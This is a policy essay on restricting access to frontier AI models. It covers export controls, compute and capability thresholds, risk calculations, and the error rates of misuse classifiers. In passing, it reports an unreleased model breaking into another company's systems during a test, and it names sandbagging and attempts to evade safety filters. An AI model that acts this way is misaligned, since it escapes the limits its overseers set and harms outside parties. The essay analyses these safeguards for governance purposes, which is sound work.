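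Foreign suppliers sometimes delay a release or limit what a model can do. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing skill back in.

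Refusing access lengthens the delay only if every capable supplier refuses. China's draft export list would prohibit exports of AI that writes malicious code by itself. This might help if the list applies to general models, but it is unclear whether it does.

### Earlier controls on software

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that these controls delayed adversaries' technology but didn't prevent them from acquiring it. However, CoCom mostly dealt with machines and materials, and software has been harder to keep from spreading.

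In the 1990s, US companies could generally export encryption software only in a weakened form, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find one using idle computers. Foreign customers could buy stronger software elsewhere. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the limits in 2000. By then it had also lost some of the free-speech lawsuits over them.

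The controls may have slowed the everyday use of strong encryption for a few years, which was part of what officials wanted. They also left a vulnerability, which researchers discovered in 2015. An attacker could make many browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade keys, and then read traffic that users thought was secure.

A leading AI model is much harder to copy than an encryption program, which a few programmers could write from published mathematics. Fewer companies can supply such a model, so refusing access should work better, at least until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable one.

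Controls on intrusion software, meaning tools that secretly get into a device, had a narrower purpose, which was mainly to restrict companies selling spyware to repressive governments. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, added systems for creating and operating intrusion software to its control list. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its rules in 2015, security researchers objected that the wording also covered work needed to find and report flaws. The Wassenaar countries added exemptions for that work in 2017, and BIS did not issue its rule until 2021.

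The controls did give governments some power over individual sellers. Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export permission in 2016. Spyware customers usually depend on the seller for updates, as API users depend on their provider, so a government can cut them off by acting against the seller. But Israel kept licensing exports of Pegasus, a spyware product from the Israeli company NSO Group, and some customers used it against journalists.

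### What refusal costs

Refusing access to everyone abroad would also block organizations that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and people who fix software. Many industrial equipment makers are German or Japanese, and their American customers can't install a fix until the manufacturer writes it.

A ban on foreign nationals would also lock some engineers at AI companies out of their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say it locks out most of them, and put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading US AI companies at up to 70 percent. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the June order exempted. Still, losing even a fifth of a safety team would conflict with the order's aim of improving safety.

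Customers may also switch suppliers and not come back. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as open to users in any country. Z.ai must have finished most of the work on the model before the order, so the order only gave it a selling point. The Japanese company Sakana also promoted its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before the order, and price may explain more of it than the order does. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Kimi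 K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, with a similar score (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A customer who already has a cheaper alternative needs little reason to switch, and the US provider then loses the revenue and the chance to notice if the customer is dangerous.

### Judging whether denial buys useful time

Suppose a US company is about to release a hosted model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in the controllers that run water plants. Officials are considering whether to deny access to everyone abroad. The figures below are invented, except for the hacking lag.

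1. Name the ability and the people who shouldn't have it. Here the ability is breaking into water plants, and the people are criminal gangs and hostile intelligence services.
2. Test the substitutes on that ability. Officials try the new model and the best open-weight and foreign models on the same controllers. The new model succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the best substitute 10 percent.
3. Estimate when a substitute will catch up. With a hacking lag of six to seven months and a model that nobody has used yet, refusal could gain about six months. If the model had been on sale since the summer, the gain might be close to zero.
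4. Estimate who would get in anyway. Identity checks might stop most gangs, but an intelligence service can probably buy accounts from resellers or recruit an American. The six months apply mainly to the gangs.
5. Ask what defenders will finish in that time. The manufacturers need two months to write fixes, and most plants need another three to install them, so six months is enough. But half the manufacturers are foreign, and they need the model to find the flaws.
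6. Compare the benefit with the cost of the narrowest refusal that would work, and set a date to repeat the tests.

Refusing everyone abroad fails at the fifth step, because half the manufacturers would spend the six months waiting for access. Refusing the hacking ability to unknown users in every country, while giving it to the manufacturers and the water plants, would probably be worth doing for about six months. If the best substitute had succeeded 55 percent of the time at the second step, refusing anyone would have achieved little, and the officials could have started warning the plants immediately.

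## Setting a threshold for the model

The officials in the water-plant example already knew which model to worry about. But they can't test every new model against every kind of target, so they need a rule for deciding which models to test and how bad a result has to be before they restrict access. The rule can depend on how large a model is, what it can do, how much harm it is likely to cause, or how much harm it adds beyond what rival models already allow.

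### Compute, size and rank

Training compute is the number of calculations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. For a typical language model, a rough formula is:

- Training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token takes about 9 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is just under 10^26, where California's law on advanced AI starts to apply. The US control on model weights that BIS rescinded in November 2026 used the same threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

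China's draft export list of October 2026 has three numerical tests for large models. A model meets them if its training took 10^26 operations, it has 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the global top ten.

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's records. Neither step requires agreement about how viruses work. But a model's abilities depend on more than compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, so a model with that ability could be trained below a 10^26 threshold. Distillation can also give a model skills that its own training compute doesn't reflect.

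A general threshold can also miss specialist models, because a model that designs proteins or viruses can be dangerous at a small fraction of a chatbot's size. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Parameter count is a poorer guide than compute, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, had about 1 trillion parameters but used about 32 billion per token.

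A top-ten test doesn't need updating as models improve. However, it always covers ten models, no matter how many are dangerous, and which ten it covers depends on the ranking officials use. Its main advantage is that a model drops out once ten better ones exist, so the restriction on it can end without officials lifting it, though the size tests would still cover a very large model.

A government can reasonably use compute to decide which developers have to test their models, but it shouldn't use compute alone to decide who gets access, because compute doesn't measure anything about weapons.

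### Capability levels

The largest US developers use capability thresholds, which name an ability and require stronger safeguards once a model has it. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The table paraphrases the weapons-related levels.

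| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Baseline for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Higher level: replaces the world-class specialist that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | None | For the higher level, the best AI models of 2023 |
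| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this across many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal | For the High biological level, the tools of 2021 |
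| Google | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower level covers significant but not severe harm. Both include radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

Capability levels reflect people's concerns more directly than compute does, and a developer can test for them before release. Whether a model counts depends on the level it reaches, regardless of its size.

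The wording is weak because it relies mostly on *significantly* and *meaningful*, and none of the companies defines either word with a number. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High biological level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. These readings differ by a factor of 10,000, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed the level.

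The levels also have gaps. Anthropic's policy has no level for hacking, although hacking was the government's stated concern when it shut off Anthropic's models in June. OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in a separate research category, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. The levels mostly describe novices, small groups or well-funded teams. In 2025 Anthropic had a level for help to "moderately resourced state programs", but the current policy doesn't include it. That is a large omission for someone asking about proliferation in the arms-control sense. The foreign engineer with the inaccurate machine tool could help a government's centrifuge programme without coming near most of these levels.

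Reaching a level doesn't necessarily restrict access to a model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Its framework called for halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level. It released the model to the public two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Reaching the most serious hacking level at any of the three companies therefore delayed Astra by a few weeks at most.

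That may have been the right decision, if the protections work. But it means a capability level mainly triggers safeguards, and a government that wants to restrict access has to decide separately whether those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI seems to have found the old levels a poor fit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems during a test.

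The threshold should also depend on how people access the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls misuse relatively low-stakes for models offered through an API, since a company can withdraw a model once somebody clearly misuses it, and people will probably discover small misuse before large misuse. This is fairly convincing for hacking, where most attackers start small, but less so for a contagious pathogen, because the first clear sign of misuse could be an epidemic. Still, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights should accept a lower threshold than one that plans to host the same model. OpenAI's testing rules partly account for this by suggesting that, when the company plans to release a model's weights, testers retrain the model as an attacker might.

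### California's law and the EU code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The kind closest to proliferation is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

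The law doesn't forbid anyone to release a model that poses such a risk. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains, among other things, what capability thresholds they use, but it lets them choose those thresholds.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets stricter requirements for method. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least partly on capability. They must also explain how they decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, but this code, too, lets them set the acceptable level. It describes the weapons risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing their potential impact. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both California's law and the code.

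"Catastrophic" and "severe" cover very different amounts of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's higher biological level concerns weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, which killed millions. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway left dozens of people in serious condition. It would probably meet California's definition but not OpenAI's, because most of the injuries were milder.

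### Tolerable risk

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung gave the first full account of how such limits could guide decisions about AI models in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They observed that AI companies defined their thresholds by capability and did not seem to use risk thresholds, although other industries do. Aviation regulators, for example, accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

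A decision-maker can estimate a model's risk and compare it directly with the risk threshold, or determine what ability would push the risk past the threshold and test the model for that ability. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the second method because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved.

This example applies the formula for added harm from the discussion of uplift to a biological weapon. All the inputs are invented. Suppose 10 groups a year attempt an attack, access to a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.15 percent, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people.

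- Expected added deaths = 10 × (0.15% − 0.10%) × 100,000 = 500 a year

If safeguards remove 95 percent of the added chance, the figure falls to 25 a year. These figures are averages over a very long time. Without safeguards, the model would cause about one extra successful attack every 200 years, so a company could run it for decades without learning from experience whether the estimate was right.

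Suppose also that officials will tolerate at most 100 expected added deaths a year. The model meets this limit with its safeguards but not without them. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time by a factor of ten.

| Input changed | Lower value: deaths without / with safeguards | Higher value: deaths without / with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year: 1 or 100 | 50 / 2.5 | 5,000 / 250 |
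| Added chance: 0.005 or 0.5 percentage points | 50 / 2.5 | 5,000 / 250 |
| Deaths per success: 10,000 or 1 million | 50 / 2.5 | 5,000 / 250 |
| Share of added chance that gets past safeguards: 0.5% or 50% | 500 / 2.5 | 500 / 250 |

If any one input is ten times higher, the model fails even with safeguards. If the attempts, the added chance or the deaths are a tenth as large, it passes without safeguards. If all four inputs were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the figure with safeguards could be as low as 0.0025 or as high as 250,000.

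Errors of that size are plausible. Attempts at biological attacks are rare and secret, and access to a model might encourage more of them. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 78,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 percent, but the Active Site laboratory trial had 153 people in total. Researchers therefore have to estimate the added chance by combining estimates for separate steps, and small errors at each step multiply.

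The 95 percent figure is also doubtful, partly because safeguards are sometimes switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, so the gap may have added little risk. But if 5 percent of the dangerous use in the example bypassed the filters, expected deaths would nearly double, from 25 to 49 a year.

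Officials can still use the calculation to work backwards from a limit on expected deaths to a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is 100 deaths a year, with 10 attempts a year and 100,000 deaths per success. The model could then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points without safeguards, or 0.2 points with safeguards that remove 95 percent of the increase. Evaluators can test a model against that threshold, and anyone who disagrees with it has to dispute a particular input.

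Later work has filled in parts of this method. In 2025, Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI proposed requiring, for each capability level, enough protection to keep the risk below a stated limit. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. With safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, it fell to 0.4 percent. Those medians imply that the AI capability would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year without the two measures and about 100 with them. The estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the invented figures above are not absurd.

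### How uncertainty should count

Putting the most likely value of each input into the formula usually understates the risk. Suppose officials think the added chance is equally likely to be 0.005, 0.05 or 0.5 percentage points. The middle value gives 500 deaths a year, but the average, 0.185 points, gives 1,850, because the highest value raises the average much more than the lowest value reduces it. With safeguards the figure is about 93, which only just passes. A model can therefore fail because its risk is uncertain, and better tests could make it pass without any change to the model.

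AI companies allow for uncertainty by building in safety margins. Google sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI treats the result of any one test as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous one, but dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support such an exact number.

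Another approach is to act unless the developer can rule out the danger, as OpenAI did in August. This works well when more tests can settle the question within weeks, but badly as a permanent rule, since nobody can prove that a capable model will never help anyone build a weapon. A government that restricts access because of an unanswered question should name the test that would answer it and set a date for the result.

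Counting expected deaths also treats one disaster that kills 100,000 people as equal to 100,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators treat the single disaster as worse. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites cut the tolerable frequency of an accident a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in the number of deaths. A rule that strict would probably forbid much ordinary work on pathogens as well as AI models. A milder version seems reasonable, since a society may not recover from a very large disaster as it does from many small ones.

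### Comparison with rival models

A threshold for marginal risk can count rival companies' models among the tools people already have, on the grounds that refusing access achieves little if users can download an equally good model.

All three companies allow for this, on different conditions. Google may accept a release more readily if a comparable public model has weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, it has to rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

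Anthropic's current policy relies on the argument more openly. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still commits to at least its existing safeguards at both biological and chemical levels, regardless of its competitors. When a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

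The illustrative figures also show how a series of small additions can get past such a threshold. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 100 expected deaths a year to what existing models make possible. Five companies release models in turn, and each model passes because it raises the chance of a successful attack by only 0.01 percentage points, which adds 100 expected deaths a year. Together they raise the chance from 0.10 to 0.15 percent and add 500 expected deaths a year, the same increase that the regulator would have rejected in a single release.

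Regulators can fix this by keeping two baselines. They should measure AI's total contribution against a fixed point, such as the tools of 2021, and compare a model with its rivals only to decide whether refusing access to it would help. The companies' capability levels already work roughly like this, and so does California's law. The law excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

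### When to lift a restriction

Suppose, in the illustrative model, that somebody publishes an open-weight model that raises the chance of success to 0.14 percent. Access to the hosted model now adds 0.01 percentage points without safeguards, or 100 expected deaths a year, and about 5 deaths with them. If the limit is 100, officials can let the public use the hosted model. The open-weight model still adds 400 expected deaths a year by itself, but keeping people away from the hosted model now prevents much less of the danger.

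Officials should therefore lift the refusal requirement but keep the less burdensome protections. Logging and reporting dangerous requests is still useful when the same help is available elsewhere, because some attackers will use the monitored service if it is better or more convenient. Officials would also need to put more effort into defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

The substitute has to match the restricted ability. Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, so a rule based on general scores could lift a hacking restriction too early. Another hosted model with working filters is also a poor substitute, because the users the restriction is meant to stop can't get the help there either. A better reason to end a restriction is that defenders have fixed the flaws or DNA suppliers have started to screen their customers.

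### Who should set the number

For now, companies mostly set their own thresholds and decide whether they have met them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final judgement on a risk report. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. These people know the models best, but they gain from a release, and the people who might die in an attack have no part in the decision. Anthropic says third parties overseeing all the leading developers would be the best judges.

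Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds. That seems right for the limit itself, since how many deaths to tolerate in exchange for a useful technology is a question of values, not engineering. The limit should also depend on the model's benefits. Officials might accept 100 expected deaths a year from a model that greatly speeds up vaccine research, but refuse ten from one that mostly writes advertisements.

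Intelligence agencies know most about attempts, testing centres such as CAISI can measure ability, and the provider has records of how its safeguards perform. If a regulator published the limit and a range for each of these inputs, it would reveal little to attackers. Publishing them would also make it harder for officials to set a limit after the fact to punish a company they dislike, which some people suspected in June.

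Governments have done little of this so far. The June letter contained no general threshold, and the framework that US companies agreed to in August is secret. China's Ministry of Commerce did better on procedure by inviting the public to comment for a month on the technical indicators in its draft as well as on the list of technologies.

### A published entry on the export list

Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical parameters of a control on AI models in 0Y521, a holding category that BIS created in 2012 for items it wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. The Y stands for a letter that shows the type of item, so software is 0D521 and technology, which is how BIS has classified model weights, is 0E521. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it, normally for no more than two further years.

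BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada, but the entry covered only programs with all four listed features. A developer could tell from the entry whether its program was covered, which no AI company could do with the letter to Anthropic.

A similar entry for AI models would need a measurable feature. It might cover models that, with their safeguards off, complete a given share of attacks on a specified test network. A threshold for biology would be harder to set, because publishing a precise test could reveal which problems matter most to a weapon-maker. Developers might also train their models to score just below the threshold. A model could also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging and is among the risks OpenAI lists as subjects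 of its research.

Such an entry would identify the controlled models but wouldn't settle whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting one. Under BIS's published opinions, the company would need a licence to send the weights abroad but could go on serving foreign users through an API. To restrict API access, BIS would have to keep the position it took in June or get new powers from Congress. The entry also wouldn't cover published weights, so BIS would have to track how quickly open-weight models reached the same score. Because those models lag by six or seven months in hacking ability, BIS would need to repeat the comparison well before the end of the entry's first year.

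## Setting thresholds for answers and users

A provider can keep selling a model that crosses a capability threshold if it withholds some of the model's answers. Anthropic still does this in version 5.2, where the public Fable and the restricted Mythos remain one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The difference between them is an output threshold, a rule for which answers a model may give and to whom.

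*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information causes harm, which is more useful to a provider than a list of forbidden topics.

### Which answers to withhold

A provider first has to choose which subjects to filter. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5's filters flagged prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building cutting-edge AI. Only the first three have much to do with weapons. The other two at least partly protect Anthropic's business, so a government relying on a provider's list would need to know why each subject was on it.

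The provider also decides how much of a subject to restrict. In 2025, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. A year later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, an update let through most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. The breadth of the ban therefore depended on how precise the filter was as well as how dangerous the subject was.

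Even a perfect topic filter would block some good work, because good and bad uses often share a method. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

Providers must next decide how specific and actionable an answer may be. Bostrom distinguishes idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to create a risk, from data hazards, where the risk comes from details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Most ideas for weapons are old and widely known, so providers mainly have to worry about details.

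OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company limits answers by type of user, with a published flaw in web software as the example. An ordinary user who asks for a working exploit gets a refusal and an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. A verified defender gets the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but the model won't attack a live website. A more permissive version for specialists writes a program to attack live targets, and in OpenAI's demonstration it broke into a test service.

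The subject stayed the same throughout, but the answers differed in how much skilled work they left for the user. That seems a better measure than the number of technical details. Someone whose experiment has already failed may have no use for a long list of laboratory settings and may need only one sentence naming the mistake.

Refusing to give a specific answer achieves little if the answer adds nothing to what is already published. The one exception is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, where pointing out the most potent facts can increase the risk even if those facts are already known. For example, a model that picks three papers out of a thousand tells the user which ones are useful, and none of the papers contains that information.

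Whatever an answer's legal status, a workable test is whether someone with the user's skills could find the same complete answer in a single public source. A provider could have a second model search for such a source, though the cost would probably limit this to answers that a filter has already flagged. The flaw in OpenAI's demonstration was public, but a public description of a flaw would not count as the same answer if the model had written a program that exploits it.

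Finally, the provider may need to know who the user is, where they work, whether their employer has authorized the work, and what the work is for. Documents can establish most of this. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, requires applicants to describe their organization and proposed uses. But documents are poor evidence of intent. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins would probably have passed every identity check that providers now make.

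### Counting answers together

A user can split weapons work into questions that look harmless one at a time. US officials have long had the same problem with documents. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information let them classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection revealed something the separate items did not.

A provider could assess users better by counting how many parts of a dangerous project their answers cover than by adding up a risk score for each answer. Adding up scores would mainly flag heavy users, since someone who asks 2,000 questions scored at 0.001 reaches the same total as someone who asks two questions scored at 1. Suppose a device takes six difficult steps to make. A user who asks forty questions about one step is probably a specialist in it, whereas few people except a builder need help with five of the six.

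Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes conversations and then examines many summaries together. According to C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, this can reveal large-scale harms such as influence operations. It could in principle also reveal a weapons project.

A threshold for users only works if the provider can link each user's conversations. By default, Anthropic keeps conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days, and a weapons project could easily last a year. A provider could keep a short record of the dangerous steps it had helped with, and store that for longer, which would be less intrusive than keeping every conversation. It still wouldn't see questions the user sent to a rival. Companies could pool their records, but that would create a shared file on what people ask AI models, which seems hard to justify for anything less than weapons of mass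 destruction.

### How providers build and test filters

Most of these filters are classifiers, like the ones that guard Fable 5. To build one, a provider writes rules for what to block and what to allow, produces examples of both, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. Some classifiers read the prompt. Others read the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. The classifier usually gives a score, and the provider chooses a cutoff above which it acts. A lower cutoff catches more harmful conversations but also stops more harmless ones, so every filter has two error rates to report:

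- Detection rate = harmful conversations caught ÷ all harmful conversations
- False-alarm rate = harmless conversations flagged ÷ all harmless conversations

For the August update to Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions switched users to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate, saying only that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of that content.

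Anthropic has published fuller figures for this type of filter before. In January 2025, it tested its first "constitutional classifiers" on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate on ordinary traffic. A year later, Anthropic reported that a new version had cut the extra compute to about 1 percent and refusals to 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Much of the compute saving came from screening everything with a classifier that uses little compute and passing only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

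Determined people can evade filters, and they change their approach after each fix, so a detection rate measured on past attempts probably overstates future performance. Fable's classifiers include a safety margin to allow for this, and Anthropic widened it for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking than its predecessor.

### The nuclear classifier

Filtering questions about nuclear weapons is also difficult because a company can't see the secrets its filter is supposed to protect. Anthropic worked around this with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). After testing Anthropic's models for a year, NNSA staff gave the company a list of signs that separate weapons questions from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

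Anthropic couldn't give the agency its users' conversations, so the two tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so only about 80 were harmless. None of those 80 caused a false alarm, but by a common statistical rule of thumb, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 percent. Showing that it was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

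When Anthropic began running it on part of its real traffic, the classifier raised false alarms on some conversations about nuclear weapons in Middle East news. Hierarchical summarization then correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

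### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a provider receives a billion queries, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 99 percent of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 99 harmful queries and about a million harmless ones.

- Harmful queries caught = 100 × 99% = 99
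- Harmful queries missed = 100 − 99 = 1
- False alarms = 999,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1 million

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 80 people. Halving the false-alarm rate would still leave half a million false alarms.

The provider can run a second check on only the flagged queries. Suppose it confirms 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless ones. The provider can also vet professionals and exempt those who pass from the filter. Suppose these professionals account for 80 percent of the false alarms, but two of the 100 harmful queries also come from people who pass the vetting.

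| Arrangement | Harmful queries caught | Harmful queries missed | False alarms | Real alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One filter | 99 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Filter and second check | 94 | 6 | 10,000 | 1 in 107 |
| Filter and vetted users | 97 | 3 | 200,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Filter, second check and vetted users | 92 | 8 | 2,000 | 1 in 23 |

Each addition greatly reduces the false alarms but lets a few more harmful queries through. A provider could avoid the extra misses by using the second check only to decide what to do about the account. The first filter would still block all 99 harmful answers, but it would also block the million harmless ones. The second check also needs information that the first one lacked, such as the user's other conversations, because a second classifier with similar training would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

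False alarms are concentrated in a few professions. If one query in a thousand triggers a false alarm, and biologists send 1 percent of the queries but get all the false alarms, the filter wrongly stops one in ten of their queries. Average test scores can hide this concentration. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. A virologist would lose far more than 0.7 points, because the filter covers most of a virologist's work.

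### Choosing a response

How much false alarms matter depends on what the provider does after an alarm. A rough rule is to act if:

- Share of alarms that are real × harm prevented > share that are false × cost to a harmless user

If one alarm in 10,000 is real, acting on an alarm makes sense only when the harm prevented is at least about 10,000 times the cost of a mistake. If a wrongful refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, refusing makes sense when a harmful answer would do more than about $10,000 of damage on average. If wrongly closing an account costs its owner $1,000, closing it makes sense when the damage would exceed about $10 million on average. After the second check, that threshold falls to about $106,000.

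Logging is the mildest response and makes sense even when suspicion is weak. It lets the answer through, but the provider can later assess it together with other answers. Refusing stops the answer. Switching the user to a weaker model harms honest users less than refusing does, and it works if the weaker model can't give the dangerous help.

An identity check takes some of honest users' time and privacy, but it makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name. It suits requests that would be fine from most people but dangerous from a few. Trusted access goes further by giving vetted users abilities that the provider withholds from the public, usually for a stated kind of work. The vetting takes days or weeks but only has to happen once, so trusted access suits people who regularly need answers that filters would block.

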